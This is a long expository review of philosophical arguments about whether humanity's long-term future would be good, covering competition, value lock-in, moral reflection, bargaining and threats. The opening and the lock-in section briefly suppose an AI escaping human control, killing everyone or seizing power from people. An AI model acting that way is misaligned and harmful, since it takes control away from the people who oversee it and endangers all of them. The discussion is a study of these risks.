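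An AI that escaped human control and killed everyone is a special case, because it would probably settle space itself and would not need millions of years to evolve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that a future shaped by human values would be better according to nearly all moral views. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If he is right, concern about suffering gives Ana no reason to prefer human descendants to the AI.

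Survival could also be good for a pessimist if the universe already contains suffering that our descendants could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance we will discover beings elsewhere that matter morally, and that a quarter of altruistic spending would then go towards reducing what is bad in their lives. On average, 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of altruistic spending would relieve existing suffering. If agents spend 40 units on altruistic aims for every unit they spend on opposed aims, they relieve 2 units of suffering for each unit they create. Even someone who cared only about suffering would then favour survival, if side effects were neutral.

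DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses for the sake of argument but thinks that the ratio of altruistic to opposed spending is 10 to 1 at best. At that ratio, future agents would relieve only half as much suffering as they create, and they would need a ratio of 20 to 1 to break even. He expects many future agents to think that helping other beings means spreading life, which could increase extreme suffering even if everyone involved means well.

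## Competition, selection and lock-in of values

The argument from preferences assumes that many future agents will care about more than themselves. Whether they do may have little to do with how well they reason about ethics. If agents with certain goals gain wealth, territory and descendants faster than others, those goals will eventually dominate. A forecaster who understood these pressures could predict something about future goals, much as a biologist can predict that bacteria in a hospital will become resistant to antibiotics.

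### How competition could remove what we value

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, criticises the belief that because evolution has produced minds, love and science, it will go on producing valuable things. Our own history is poor evidence for this. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to ask the question would live on one of the others and look back on a record of success. The conditions that made humour, friendship and play useful to our ancestors also may not last.

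The mechanism he fears can be put in four steps:

1. Agents vary in how much they spend on things that don't help them grow, such as leisure and art.
2. Their descendants or copies tend to inherit these habits.
3. Agents who spend less on such things gain resources and multiply faster.
4. So, unless something interferes, agents who enjoy life for its own sake make up an ever smaller share of the population.

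A small advantage in growth is enough for one group to become dominant. Suppose one agent in a million cares only about growth, and that this group grows 1% a year faster than everyone else. The group will make up half the population after about 1,400 years, and all but a millionth of it after 2,800.

Few people today try to have as many descendants as possible. Hardly any men, for example, donate to every sperm bank that would accept them. Bostrom explains that our desires evolved in circumstances that no longer exist, and that neither genes nor cultures have had time to adapt. Human reproduction is also slow. Both restraints could disappear if people copied their minds onto computers, because a copy needs no childhood and a population of copies might double within days. If those who wanted to multiply doubled their numbers every day and everyone else doubled every two days, the first group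 would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 40 days. No economy could grow that fast for long, even one that expanded into space at the speed of light, so average income would fall until most agents could barely afford to exist.

He describes two ways this could end. In one, copied minds save money by hiring specialised software to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and inventive society in which nobody is conscious. In the other, the workers are conscious but do nothing except drudgery. For a hedonist, the first society would be worth about as much as an empty planet, and the second could be worth less.

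Bostrom doubts that useless display will protect activities such as poetry from competition. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because only a healthy bird can sustain one, and future agents might write poetry for similar reasons. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, and copied minds do not need them. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also provide more reliable information than a poem, using fewer resources. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

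He claims only that we have no good reason to rule out either future, not that either will happen. His argument also predicts only that goals that take a lot of resources to pursue will become rare. This leaves a wide range of possible goals, including some that we would find merely dull and others that would make the workers miserable.

### Stopping the process

One way to try to stop the process is to prevent growth-seekers from appearing. Careful checking could remove nearly all copying errors, but agents also change as they learn, grow and combine their abilities in new ways. Some people alive now would also gladly give up leisure to multiply themselves. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which agents grow fastest, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives.

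If only one country did this, its rivals would overtake it. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a moral code shared widely enough to be self-enforcing. Private generosity would probably not be enough. A million people might want happy beings to exist in the distant future, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference and spend the money on something else.

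Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, generalises the idea. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture, which spread through competitive pressure without anyone choosing it for humanity as a whole. He identifies three conditions that could each prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If defenders had that advantage, a society could devote half its wealth to music and still survive beside a ruthless neighbour, without needing anyone's permission.

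Assadi identifies three conditions under which goals would matter, without forecasting what anyone's goals will be. If none of the three holds, even universal kindness might have little effect on what happens.

A singleton brings dangers of its own. States that adopt ruinous policies today may fall behind and lose influence, which limits the damage they do. Bostrom points out in *What is a Singleton?* that nobody could overtake a singleton that went wrong, so all of civilisation would go wrong with it.

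### Can altruists compete?

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, rejects the idea that selection favours selfishness, because people have reason to survive and grow rich first, whatever they want for the distant future. Suppose you want to fill the universe with copies of yourself and I want to fill it with happy people. I would gather resources as eagerly as you, or join with others to stop you, and spend my share on happiness later, because if I started by making people happy, you would take everything else.

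If this is right, we need to explain why history doesn't look like a contest among far-sighted altruists. Christiano suggests that animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution had to give them immediate drives such as hunger and fear. People plan further ahead but are bad at passing on what they care about. Children form their own values, and a charitable foundation slowly takes on the values of the staff it hires. If future agents could design successors that shared their values exactly, these limits would no longer apply.

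Selection would then favour patience. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes. One reinvests everything and earns 5% a year, while the other spends most of the return, so that their fortune grows at 1%. After a century the first has about 49 times as much as the second. Similarly, the people with most influence in a thousand years would be the heirs of those who cared most about what happens then. People who care about their own comfort would lose influence because they spend their resources early.

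But patience is compatible with almost any goal. A dynasty that wanted only to glorify its founder could be as patient as any altruist. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, sets out his reasoning as three premises: longtermists will have disproportionate influence, they will share his values, and if both are true the future will be good by his standards. The reply disputes all three and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. The second premise seems the weakest, because selection does not support it. Christiano bases it on his impression of what people want apart from their short-term interests. If people bargain successfully, he expects the mixture of their values to be worse than his own by a factor of perhaps ten, and probably not a thousand.

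He also thinks that altruists could produce most of the future's value with only 1% of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create as many happy beings as they could. The argument would then be less fragile, since survival would still be worth a great deal if patient altruists ended up with a small share and the patient statue-builders did no harm with the rest. He is therefore more concerned with preventing disruptions to civilisation than with spreading altruism.

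Even a patient altruist might lose a race for territory. In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Both send out machines that build copies of themselves at each star they reach. The machines already carry enormous stores of information for navigation and engineering, so an added instruction to create happiness at the end would take up hardly any room. Shulman supposes that it might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years they would fall behind by

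10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 light-years,

which is tiny compared with the distance between stars. In an endless universe even this handicap would eventually prove decisive. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end before the gap can matter.

Robin Hanson, whose work on races to settle space Shulman was answering, agreed that this could work but said it would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a machine than to find a patient human. Another reader wondered who would give up resources for happiness billions of years away, and whether settlers could defend what they had taken without using all of it for weapons. The calculation shows that one goal need not handicap those who have it, as long as they can postpone acting on it, but it doesn't show that anyone will have that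 goal.

In an appendix on whether concern for others will last, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that altruism evolved as a shortcut. Our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives and couldn't work out when helping someone would benefit the helper, so it was useful for helping to feel good. A being that was better at calculating this could help only as much as served its own interests, which would make real kindness wasteful. In response, they cite Christiano's point about patience, Shulman's point that good aims are only a small disadvantage, and the possibility that future generations will coordinate to stop selection if they see what they are losing to it.

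Brauner and Grosse-Holz also report that Brian Tomasik accepts the reasoning about patience but doubts that people who plan for the very long term will outdo governments and companies that plan for the medium term. Humane values have only mild control over the world now, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that concern for others, which can mean hatred as well as love, will end up somewhere in the very wide range between none at all and more than today. They think there is a considerable probability that a considerable fraction of future preferences will involve such concern.

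### Values suited to expansion

In the series of posts *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) argues that the civilisations that control the most resources will tend to have the values that most favour expansion. This selection could happen between civilisations, as those most eager to expand take the most territory, or within one, as the members most eager to expand do the same. He expects selection within a civilisation to be much stronger, unless the civilisation's values become fixed before this selection has time to happen.

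Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, argues that competition to settle space may select against concern for suffering. Settlers who want to prevent suffering as well as create happiness have to ask whether settling space will cause suffering, and then spend time and resources on avoiding it. Settlers who care only about creating happiness can leave at once, so they get further, other things being equal.

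Shulman's reply works less well for suffering. Creating happiness can be postponed until the race is over, but if the machines that do the settling can suffer, they will suffer during the race. People who care about this must either use resources to prevent it and fall behind, or accept it for the sake of what they can do afterwards. Accepting it might still be reasonable. Shulman expects the machines to be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for minds, so their suffering could be small compared with what the winners later create or prevent.

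Readers of Buhler's posts raised other doubts about how strong the selection would be. One doubt was that if ships can travel at almost the speed of light, settlers who are only mildly keen to expand will move nearly as fast as fanatical ones. One reader thought that strong selection needs many different competitors and a long time, and that the present competition to control advanced AI exerts only fairly weak pressure. Another described a case in which the effect would be very strong. If the most advanced technology could be reached only by creating software that suffers, any civilisation that refused would remain weak. Buhler himself is quite unsure how large the effect is.

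Buhler's hypothesis that selection will work against concern for suffering is the most definite forecast of goals in this debate, although it predicts the absence of a goal. Such selection wouldn't make anyone want suffering, which fits Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim that future agents are unlikely to want exactly what we would abhor. But the hypothesis undermines their hope that a little concern for powerless beings will prevent most of the harm that comes from indifference. Buhler infers that the stronger this selection is, the more we might want to prioritize preventing vast amounts of suffering over reducing other long-term risks.

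In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked more generally whether goodness can compete. He separates this from whether human workers can compete, since he expects machines to outperform them at nearly everything. A parent who isn't strong can hire a guard, and the parent's love then directs the guard's strength. Human values could similarly direct the work of machines, so the question is whether good values put those who hold them at a disadvantage.

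Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two problems. The first is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to spend less and so could gain from an agreement. Better technology may make such agreements easier to enforce. The second, harder problem arises when one side's values give it an advantage. Christiano calls the assumption that this doesn't happen "strategy-stealing", because good agents can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, then use those resources for their own goals. Under this assumption, a utilitarian and an agent that wants to make paperclips could behave identically for a billion years and differ only in what they finally built.

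Locusts seem to break the assumption. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and no treaty would tempt them, because they want to burn galaxies. If this made them 1% faster, their lead after 10 billion light-years would be 100 million light-years, instead of Shulman's hundredth of a light-year. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to burn resources too wherever the extra speed is worth more to them than what they burn, so their disadvantage would come only from the galaxies they choose to keep. Nobody knows enough about the engineering to say how large it would be. Carlsmith also lists less exotic handicaps for good agents, who may refuse to lie, stop to reflect, or have fragile human beings to protect.

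He suspects that the assumption fails in important ways and that the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal. He is uneasy about this, since restraint might mean forbidding people to create certain kinds of mind, and a power able to enforce such a ban could do terrible things. He also warns against assuming that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would have to be highly intelligent to build their ships, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. One reader was more optimistic about the competition, guessing an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, so that leaving locusts unrestrained would reduce the future's value by about 20%.

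Carlsmith asks when future agents' wanting something would be enough to bring it about, and his answer depends on the physics of space travel and war. He does not predict what those agents will want.

### When values could become fixed

Selection needs time, and it stops if values become fixed. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post about the threat of lock-in, uses "lock-in" for a feature of the world that becomes stable for centuries, millennia or longer. It adds that MacAskill's term "persistent path-dependence" might be more precise. An event has persistent path-dependent effects if it makes the future predictably better or worse for an extremely long time, even if much else keeps changing.

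In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that such events are fairly likely within our lifetimes. Tyrants and churches have often hoped to rule for ever, and they failed because rulers died, heirs disagreed, subjects rebelled and neighbours invaded. He expects new technology to weaken these sources of change by giving people greater control over the future and reducing disruption. Several developments could contribute:

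- AI systems as capable as people could enforce a constitution without growing tired or changing sides.
- A ruler who did not age would need no heir.
- People could design their successors to share their values, or alter their own minds so that they never had doubts.
- A group that held power over the whole world would face no foreign rivals.
- The first settlers of other star systems might keep them indefinitely, if attackers could not dislodge them.

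A group could gain permanent control in stages. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* introduces the idea of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. Its example is a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years, and can use those years to find ways of staying longer. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each decade, their chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if they halve the risk every decade, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81%.

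In Forethought's essay, MacAskill roughly estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. For example, suppose the future will be worth either +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1. The variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the probability of the good future from 50% to either 79% or 21%. MacAskill attributes most of the fall he expects to causes other than extinction or AI taking power from people.

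This matters for the case for preventing extinction because a longtermist might focus on survival on the grounds that only extinction is permanent, while laws, customs and moral reforms all fade in time. Forethought objects that this argument doesn't justify some of longtermists' usual priorities, such as preventing an AI takeover. AI systems that seized power would presumably keep some kind of civilisation running, so the takeover would matter in the long run only if the difference between their values and human values persisted. Anyone who believes that this difference would persist already accepts that values can lock in.

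There are reasons to doubt that they will. A government that wanted to fix its values permanently would need to anticipate every threat to them, including threats from its own members. Carlsmith points out that selection operates at many levels, among individuals, departments and ideas. He adds that agents who pursue power for some further purpose may come to want it for its own sake. A regime might be able to prevent this only by forbidding learning and experiment. The numbers in the example above also depend on leaders continuing to get better at holding on to power, but each new technology could help their opponents instead.

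MacAskill's argument is about when the goals that matter will be chosen, and it neither predicts which values would win nor depends on knowing them. If lock-in comes soon, the forecaster has to predict who will hold power then and what they will want. Those in power may be people already alive, or AI systems that such people will build, so the forecaster has at least something to study. If lock-in doesn't come, today's leaders matter much less, and the forecast has to cover the slower pressures that Bostrom and Buhler describe.

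Suppose there is a 40% chance that values lock in this century, that the likely winners would produce a future worth +20, and that continued competition would produce one worth −5. Then

S = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−5) = +5.

If the winners' future would be worth −10 instead, S is −7. With a 90% chance of lock-in and the original figures, S is 17.5, and doubling the harm from competition would lower it only to 17. A forecaster who thinks lock-in is very likely therefore has to be right about the winners but needs to know little about evolution in space.

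Selection remains relevant because the winners will themselves have come through a competition. The reader who thought the pressure was weak was talking about this competition. He said that the people now trying to control the most advanced AI seem hungrier for power than average, though not drastically so, and that the trend could reverse if, for example, the American government took over the projects.

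## Moral reflection and bargaining

The winners of a competition for power might still change their minds about what to do with it. They could study ethics for centuries with the help of machines much smarter than any philosopher, and they could make deals with people whose aims differ from theirs. If either process reliably led to a good future, we wouldn't need to know which values people will start from. In two essays published by Forethought in August 2025, *No Easy Eutopia* and *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people are unlikely to reach the best futures without aiming for them, that most people probably won't agree on what to aim for, and that bargaining offers more hope.

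### A narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure futures on the same scale as Flourishing, from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future. A future has value p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, meaning it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

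They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most readers would probably call this mostly great, but its inhabitants might be making a huge moral mistake without noticing. For example, they might stay near the Sun when they could have filled other galaxies with happy people. They might also be wrong about whether anything besides bliss matters, and so either create constantly blissful minds that lack friendship and understanding or spend vast resources on them needlessly.

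One mistake could be so costly because the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on five factors: population, happiness, freedom, variety and the treatment of digital minds. A future that scores 0.8 on all five is worth

0.8⁵ = 0.33,

so it isn't mostly great. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.1, although its average score is slightly higher. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the scores are independent, the average future is worth about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034.

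The scores may not be independent, because a society that reasons well about one moral question may reason well about others. If the five scores were always equal, the average value would rise to 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the average score for each factor stayed the same. Moorhouse makes this point in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary he wrote with MacAskill.

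The model also rules out futures worse than extinction, because a product of positive numbers can't be negative. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, a critical response, calls this a major mistake, since people might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or ignore the interests of digital minds. Moorhouse replies to a similar complaint in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely. Because the product model assumes that every future is better than extinction, we can't use it to decide whether survival is good.

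### Theories with and without a ceiling

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue more systematically from how value grows with the resources people use. For a total utilitarian, twice the resources can support about twice the value. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

A civilisation that used every galaxy could still waste most of its resources, because some uses may produce far more value than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's memories of their own experiences are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But if people could design minds for any kind of experience, the best designs might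 be far better than the rest, and most pleasant uses of a galaxy would then produce much less value than the best use.

A theory that puts an upper limit on value is not much more forgiving in practice if the limit applies to the whole universe. The universe probably contains so much value already that humanity can change the total only slightly, and the theory's value curve is almost straight over such a small range. Tarsney and Thomas's argument about large background populations is similar.

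The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. A common-sense utopia around one star might then achieve more than half of all possible value. But the result also depends on how we combine good and bad things. Suppose we limit each separately, treat them symmetrically, and subtract the bad from the good. Imagine a civilisation that fills 10²² stars with wonderful lives but allows misery on the same scale as the one-star utopia around just one. If one utopian star takes us more than halfway to the limit for good things, so does one miserable star for bad things. The future is then worth less than 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 of the maximum, so it isn't mostly great.

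We could subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. A little misery would then lower the future's value only slightly, but the value could jump strangely in other cases. Suppose a million galaxies of happiness cancel a million galaxies of misery, so that the future is as good as extinction. Adding one utopian star would make it mostly great. A reader of the summary suggested avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that gradually levels off. MacAskill agreed that this would remove the jump, but he thought it would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation.

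The same problem affects other theories that limit how good an outcome can be but not how bad. A small chance of an enormous dystopia can outweigh a large chance of a utopia of limited value. Such a theory makes a nearly ideal future easier to reach, but someone who accepts it needs much stronger evidence that the future won't be terrible.

### Is a decent future enough?

Many people would say that a peaceful, abundant future would already achieve most of what matters, even if nobody settles another galaxy. MacAskill defended the appeal of this view in March 2025, in a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. He imagined a common-sense utopia that lasts five billion years but never leaves the solar system. If value grows in proportion to resources, we should give up this utopia for a gamble with about a 1 in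 10²² chance of an ideal civilisation around every reachable star, and near-term extinction otherwise. He considered this the most problematic implication of classical utilitarianism.

He was also uncomfortable with a much less extreme gamble, in which he could have the common-sense utopia for certain or take a 10% chance of one twenty times as large, with extinction otherwise. The gamble has twice the expected size. Tyler John, a researcher and philanthropic adviser, replied that it would be strange if value stopped growing at some particular population. Lukas Gloor preferred to defend the modest future by appealing to people alive now. He said that future would give them and their loved ones continuity, and that many of them have no goals that require vast resources.

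By August, MacAskill and Moorhouse had concluded that the intuition favouring a common-sense utopia over a gamble on the best future is mistaken as a judgement of value. They allow that taking the gamble might still be wrong, since someone can hope for an outcome and yet think it wrong to risk other people's lives for it. So a person who refuses the gamble hasn't necessarily shown that the common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the best future.

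The dispute matters more for the size of S than for its sign. A common-sense utopia may be worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible future, but it is still better than extinction. Moorhouse stresses in the discussion thread that it could contain far more joy and freedom than people have enjoyed so far.

Someone who thinks a decent future is enough therefore needs a less demanding forecast. They have to predict peace, wealth and freedom, but not that people will discover the best possible use of a galaxy. They still have to consider what future people will value, because the common-sense utopia includes very little suffering among animals and digital minds, and greater wealth wouldn't guarantee this if people didn't care about those beings.

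### Wanting whatever is good

A society that does aim at the best future must be willing to revise its aims. Imagine Ruth and Nadia both give money to protect forests. Ruth loves forests and would keep giving even if she learned that the money would do more good elsewhere. Nadia gives because she thinks this is the best use of her money, and would switch if she learned otherwise. Philosophers say Nadia wants to do good *de dicto*, meaning she wants whatever turns out to be good. Ruth wants to do good only *de re*, because she wants a particular thing that she believes is good.

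People like Ruth may do a great deal of good, but if the target is narrow and their present values miss it, they have no reason to change course. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore ask whether most people with power will come to hold an accurate moral view and want to act on it. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts were optimistic about this. Some readers thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

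One reason for optimism is that people often disagree about ethics because they disagree about facts. Two people may argue about euthanasia, for example, because they expect different consequences from legalising it. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* applies this idea to religion. It argues that Catholicism is false and that Catholics would give it up after enough reflection, so a Catholic and a hedonist might want the same things if both thought for long enough. The general point doesn't depend on this premise, which a Catholic would reject. Advanced AI could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, and might find moral arguments that no human would have thought of.

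MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough. People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences may want to create very different lives. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could become large as they reflect more.

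Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church ended its support for polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If future groups can live in separate star systems, they may face less of this pressure.

People may also not want to follow an argument wherever it leads, and better advice won't change their behaviour if they don't want to act on it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after years of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but would probably still buy the present.

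Wealth could make people more altruistic, because most people want only so much for themselves. But some might want to own as many galaxies as possible, or to fill space with shrines to themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and could earn about $800 billion a year from it, but give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people devote most of their resources to others.

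### If there are moral truths, and if there aren't

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there are moral truths that people who reason well could converge on. MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if realism is true, but they expect the truth to seem strange to most people and to require things most people don't want to do. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning unwelcome truths. Otherwise, they may learn the truth and ignore it, as many people do who believe they ought to give more to charity.

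Realism would offer more hope if people could recognise value directly in their experiences. People who had wonderful experiences would then tend to believe that they were good, and might discover the best ones while pursuing their own happiness. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea. But the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours, in which case self-interested people would have no reason to create them.

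Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral truths. In the version MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss most, what is good by your standards depends on what you would prefer after reflection. Morality then requires less that you wouldn't want anyway, but it is harder to see why everyone would reach the same view after reflection. To reach the same view, even two committed hedonists would have to agree on which physical systems feel pleasure and which of countless possible experiences is best. If they independently answered ten such questions, each with two equally likely answers, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten. Real people share a biology and often a culture, so their answers wouldn't be independent, but there could also be many more questions with many more possible answers.

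People can differ in how they reflect as well as in the values they start with. One person may trust strong intuitions, while another prefers a simple theory even when it has surprising implications. They may also disagree about how far reflection should change their values. Moorhouse contrasts people who want "humanity forever", with recognisably human values, and people who would welcome successors with radically different ones. One group could regard a change as moral progress while the other saw it as the loss of everything worth preserving.

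*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* questions whether reflection is the right way to discover moral truths. If people perceive these truths through a moral sense, as some philosophers have believed, an AI without that sense could be a poor guide however well it reasoned.

This debate also affects the comparison between our descendants and another civilisation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our descendants to come closer to our reflected preferences than aliens would. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is less plausible than it seems that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI. If moral truth or the nature of experience leads people to the same values, it should lead other intelligent beings there too. Without such an influence, shared human preferences are probably too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow set of values.

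Suppose there is an even chance that another civilisation would replace ours, and that reflection would lead either one to a future worth 0.5. E is then 0.25, so preventing our extinction is worth half as much as it would be if nobody replaced us. Someone who would be satisfied with a decent future has less reason to accept this conclusion, because shared human preferences may be specific enough to produce kindness and happiness even if they can't identify the best possible experience.

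### Bargaining between people with different aims

People who never agree can still make deals. *Moral trade* (Ord, 2015) uses its title term for exchanges that both sides believe make the world better or help them meet their moral obligations. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone, but both are pleased with the result. *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025), an early draft that formalises the idea, suggests that even campaigners on opposite sides of the abortion debate could find arrangements that both prefer.

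Such deals could be very valuable if people settle space. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so galaxies to the utilitarians, and both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Groups could also gain from trade if they cared about different places or times, or differed in their willingness to take risks. Sometimes they could share resources, for example by creating a society whose members are both blissful and wise. AI could help by finding deals and enforcing contracts.

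Two sides gain less from bargaining when both want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. For example, two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods can't both succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if 1 in 1,000 people had the right altruistic aims, they would make up about 1 in 100 of the people who value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. If everyone in this second group had equal resources and nobody could gain from trade, the altruists would control only about 1% of the group's resources.

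Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, published in February 2026, describes how people with unlimited wants can gain from cooperation. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy full of copies of themselves at 1,000, a galaxy full of copies of anyone else at 0, and any galaxy full of flourishing people at 1. If everyone acts alone, they make copies of themselves and each get 1,000 units of value by their own standards, but if they all create flourishing people instead, each gets 1,000,000.

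The difficulty is that each person would do better still by cheating. Someone who made copies of themselves while everyone else kept the agreement would get

999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999.

Governments usually deal with this problem by taxing people to pay for things they all value. The article's view of replacing taxes with voluntary contracts is surprisingly pessimistic, even with advanced AI. The article also discusses whether agents who reason alike could cooperate without enforcement. If my decision to create flourishing people is strong evidence that a vast number of similar agents elsewhere in the universe will do the same, I may have a reason not to cheat. That reason applies only to people who think such evidence should guide their choices.

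If the basic argument is right, whether people share even a weak preference for something good may matter more to a forecast than how altruistic they are. A preference a thousand times weaker than self-interest could still determine how a million galaxies are used. But a shared preference might also be for something worthless or cruel. The result also depends on people devoting more resources to shared goods when cooperation lets the same resources produce more of them. But some people may devote a fixed share of their resources to such goods however much that share produces, which is one way to model how people behave today.

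MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even with trade, a mostly great future is unlikely if nobody aims at the good, though a small minority doing so might be enough. People seeking wealth for themselves have made the whole world richer, but selfish people have little reason to create happy people who do nothing for them, and they might create digital servants with bad lives.

### Threats and concentrated power

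People who can bargain can also make threats. Anthis, for example, imagines a threat to torture simulated minds. Whether or not the people being threatened give in, they would probably have preferred a world without the person who threatened them. People with good values may be especially vulnerable because they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect agents to spend few resources on threats, but a few could be too many. Suppose people use 99% of their resources to create good things and 1% to carry out threats, and that a unit of resources does 100 times as much harm in a threat as it does good elsewhere. The future is then worth

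0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them. They are not sure that different groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

The damage threats do depends on the moral theory. If some threats are carried out, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a mostly great future only on theories that set an upper limit on value, subtract bad from good before applying the limit, and don't give bad things much extra weight. They are uncertain about theories without an upper limit that treat good and bad alike. On the other theories they consider, threats would probably prevent a mostly great future, and on some they could make survival worse than extinction.

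Concentrated power is dangerous even without threats, because people with no power have nothing to trade. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people would come to hold the right values and act on them. If ten people chosen at random ruled the world, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them was such a person. If a million people chosen at random shared power, they would almost certainly include many such people. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and people who seek power may be less likely than others to have good values.

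Cooperation on shared goods also depends on how many people have power. If only 500 people owned galaxies in the earlier example, each would get 500 units of value from cooperating and 1,000 from acting alone, so they would have no reason to cooperate. Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be widely spread, with a government able to collect taxes for things people jointly value. Even in a democracy, a majority could ban something that a minority rightly considered extremely valuable. If values lock in early, there may be no time for either reflection or trade.

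### MacAskill's changing estimate

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to about 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after analysing them in more depth.

If the expected future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, preventing extinction is worth ten times as much as it would be at 1%. The figures are personal judgements that MacAskill and Moorhouse don't derive from a model. But MacAskill changed his mind because of arguments about what future people will want and whether they can cooperate.

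An average of 5–10% doesn't mean that a future in that range is likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will converge on good values and create a future worth 0.8, and a 90% chance that they won't and will create one worth 0.01. Then

S = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.089.

About nine tenths of this value comes from the unlikely case in which people converge.

Carl Shulman replied to the product model that if a future depends on getting very many things right, fixing one of them still leaves it far from the best. He thought we would gain more by protecting worlds that would otherwise get things right systematically, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill answered that Shulman would be right if there were a hundred factors, but that with five there might be worlds in which only one remained to be fixed. He accepted Shulman's argument for worlds that go well because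 people converge on good values, but rejected it for worlds that seem to go well only because we have adopted a less demanding moral theory, since we can't assume that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on every theory.

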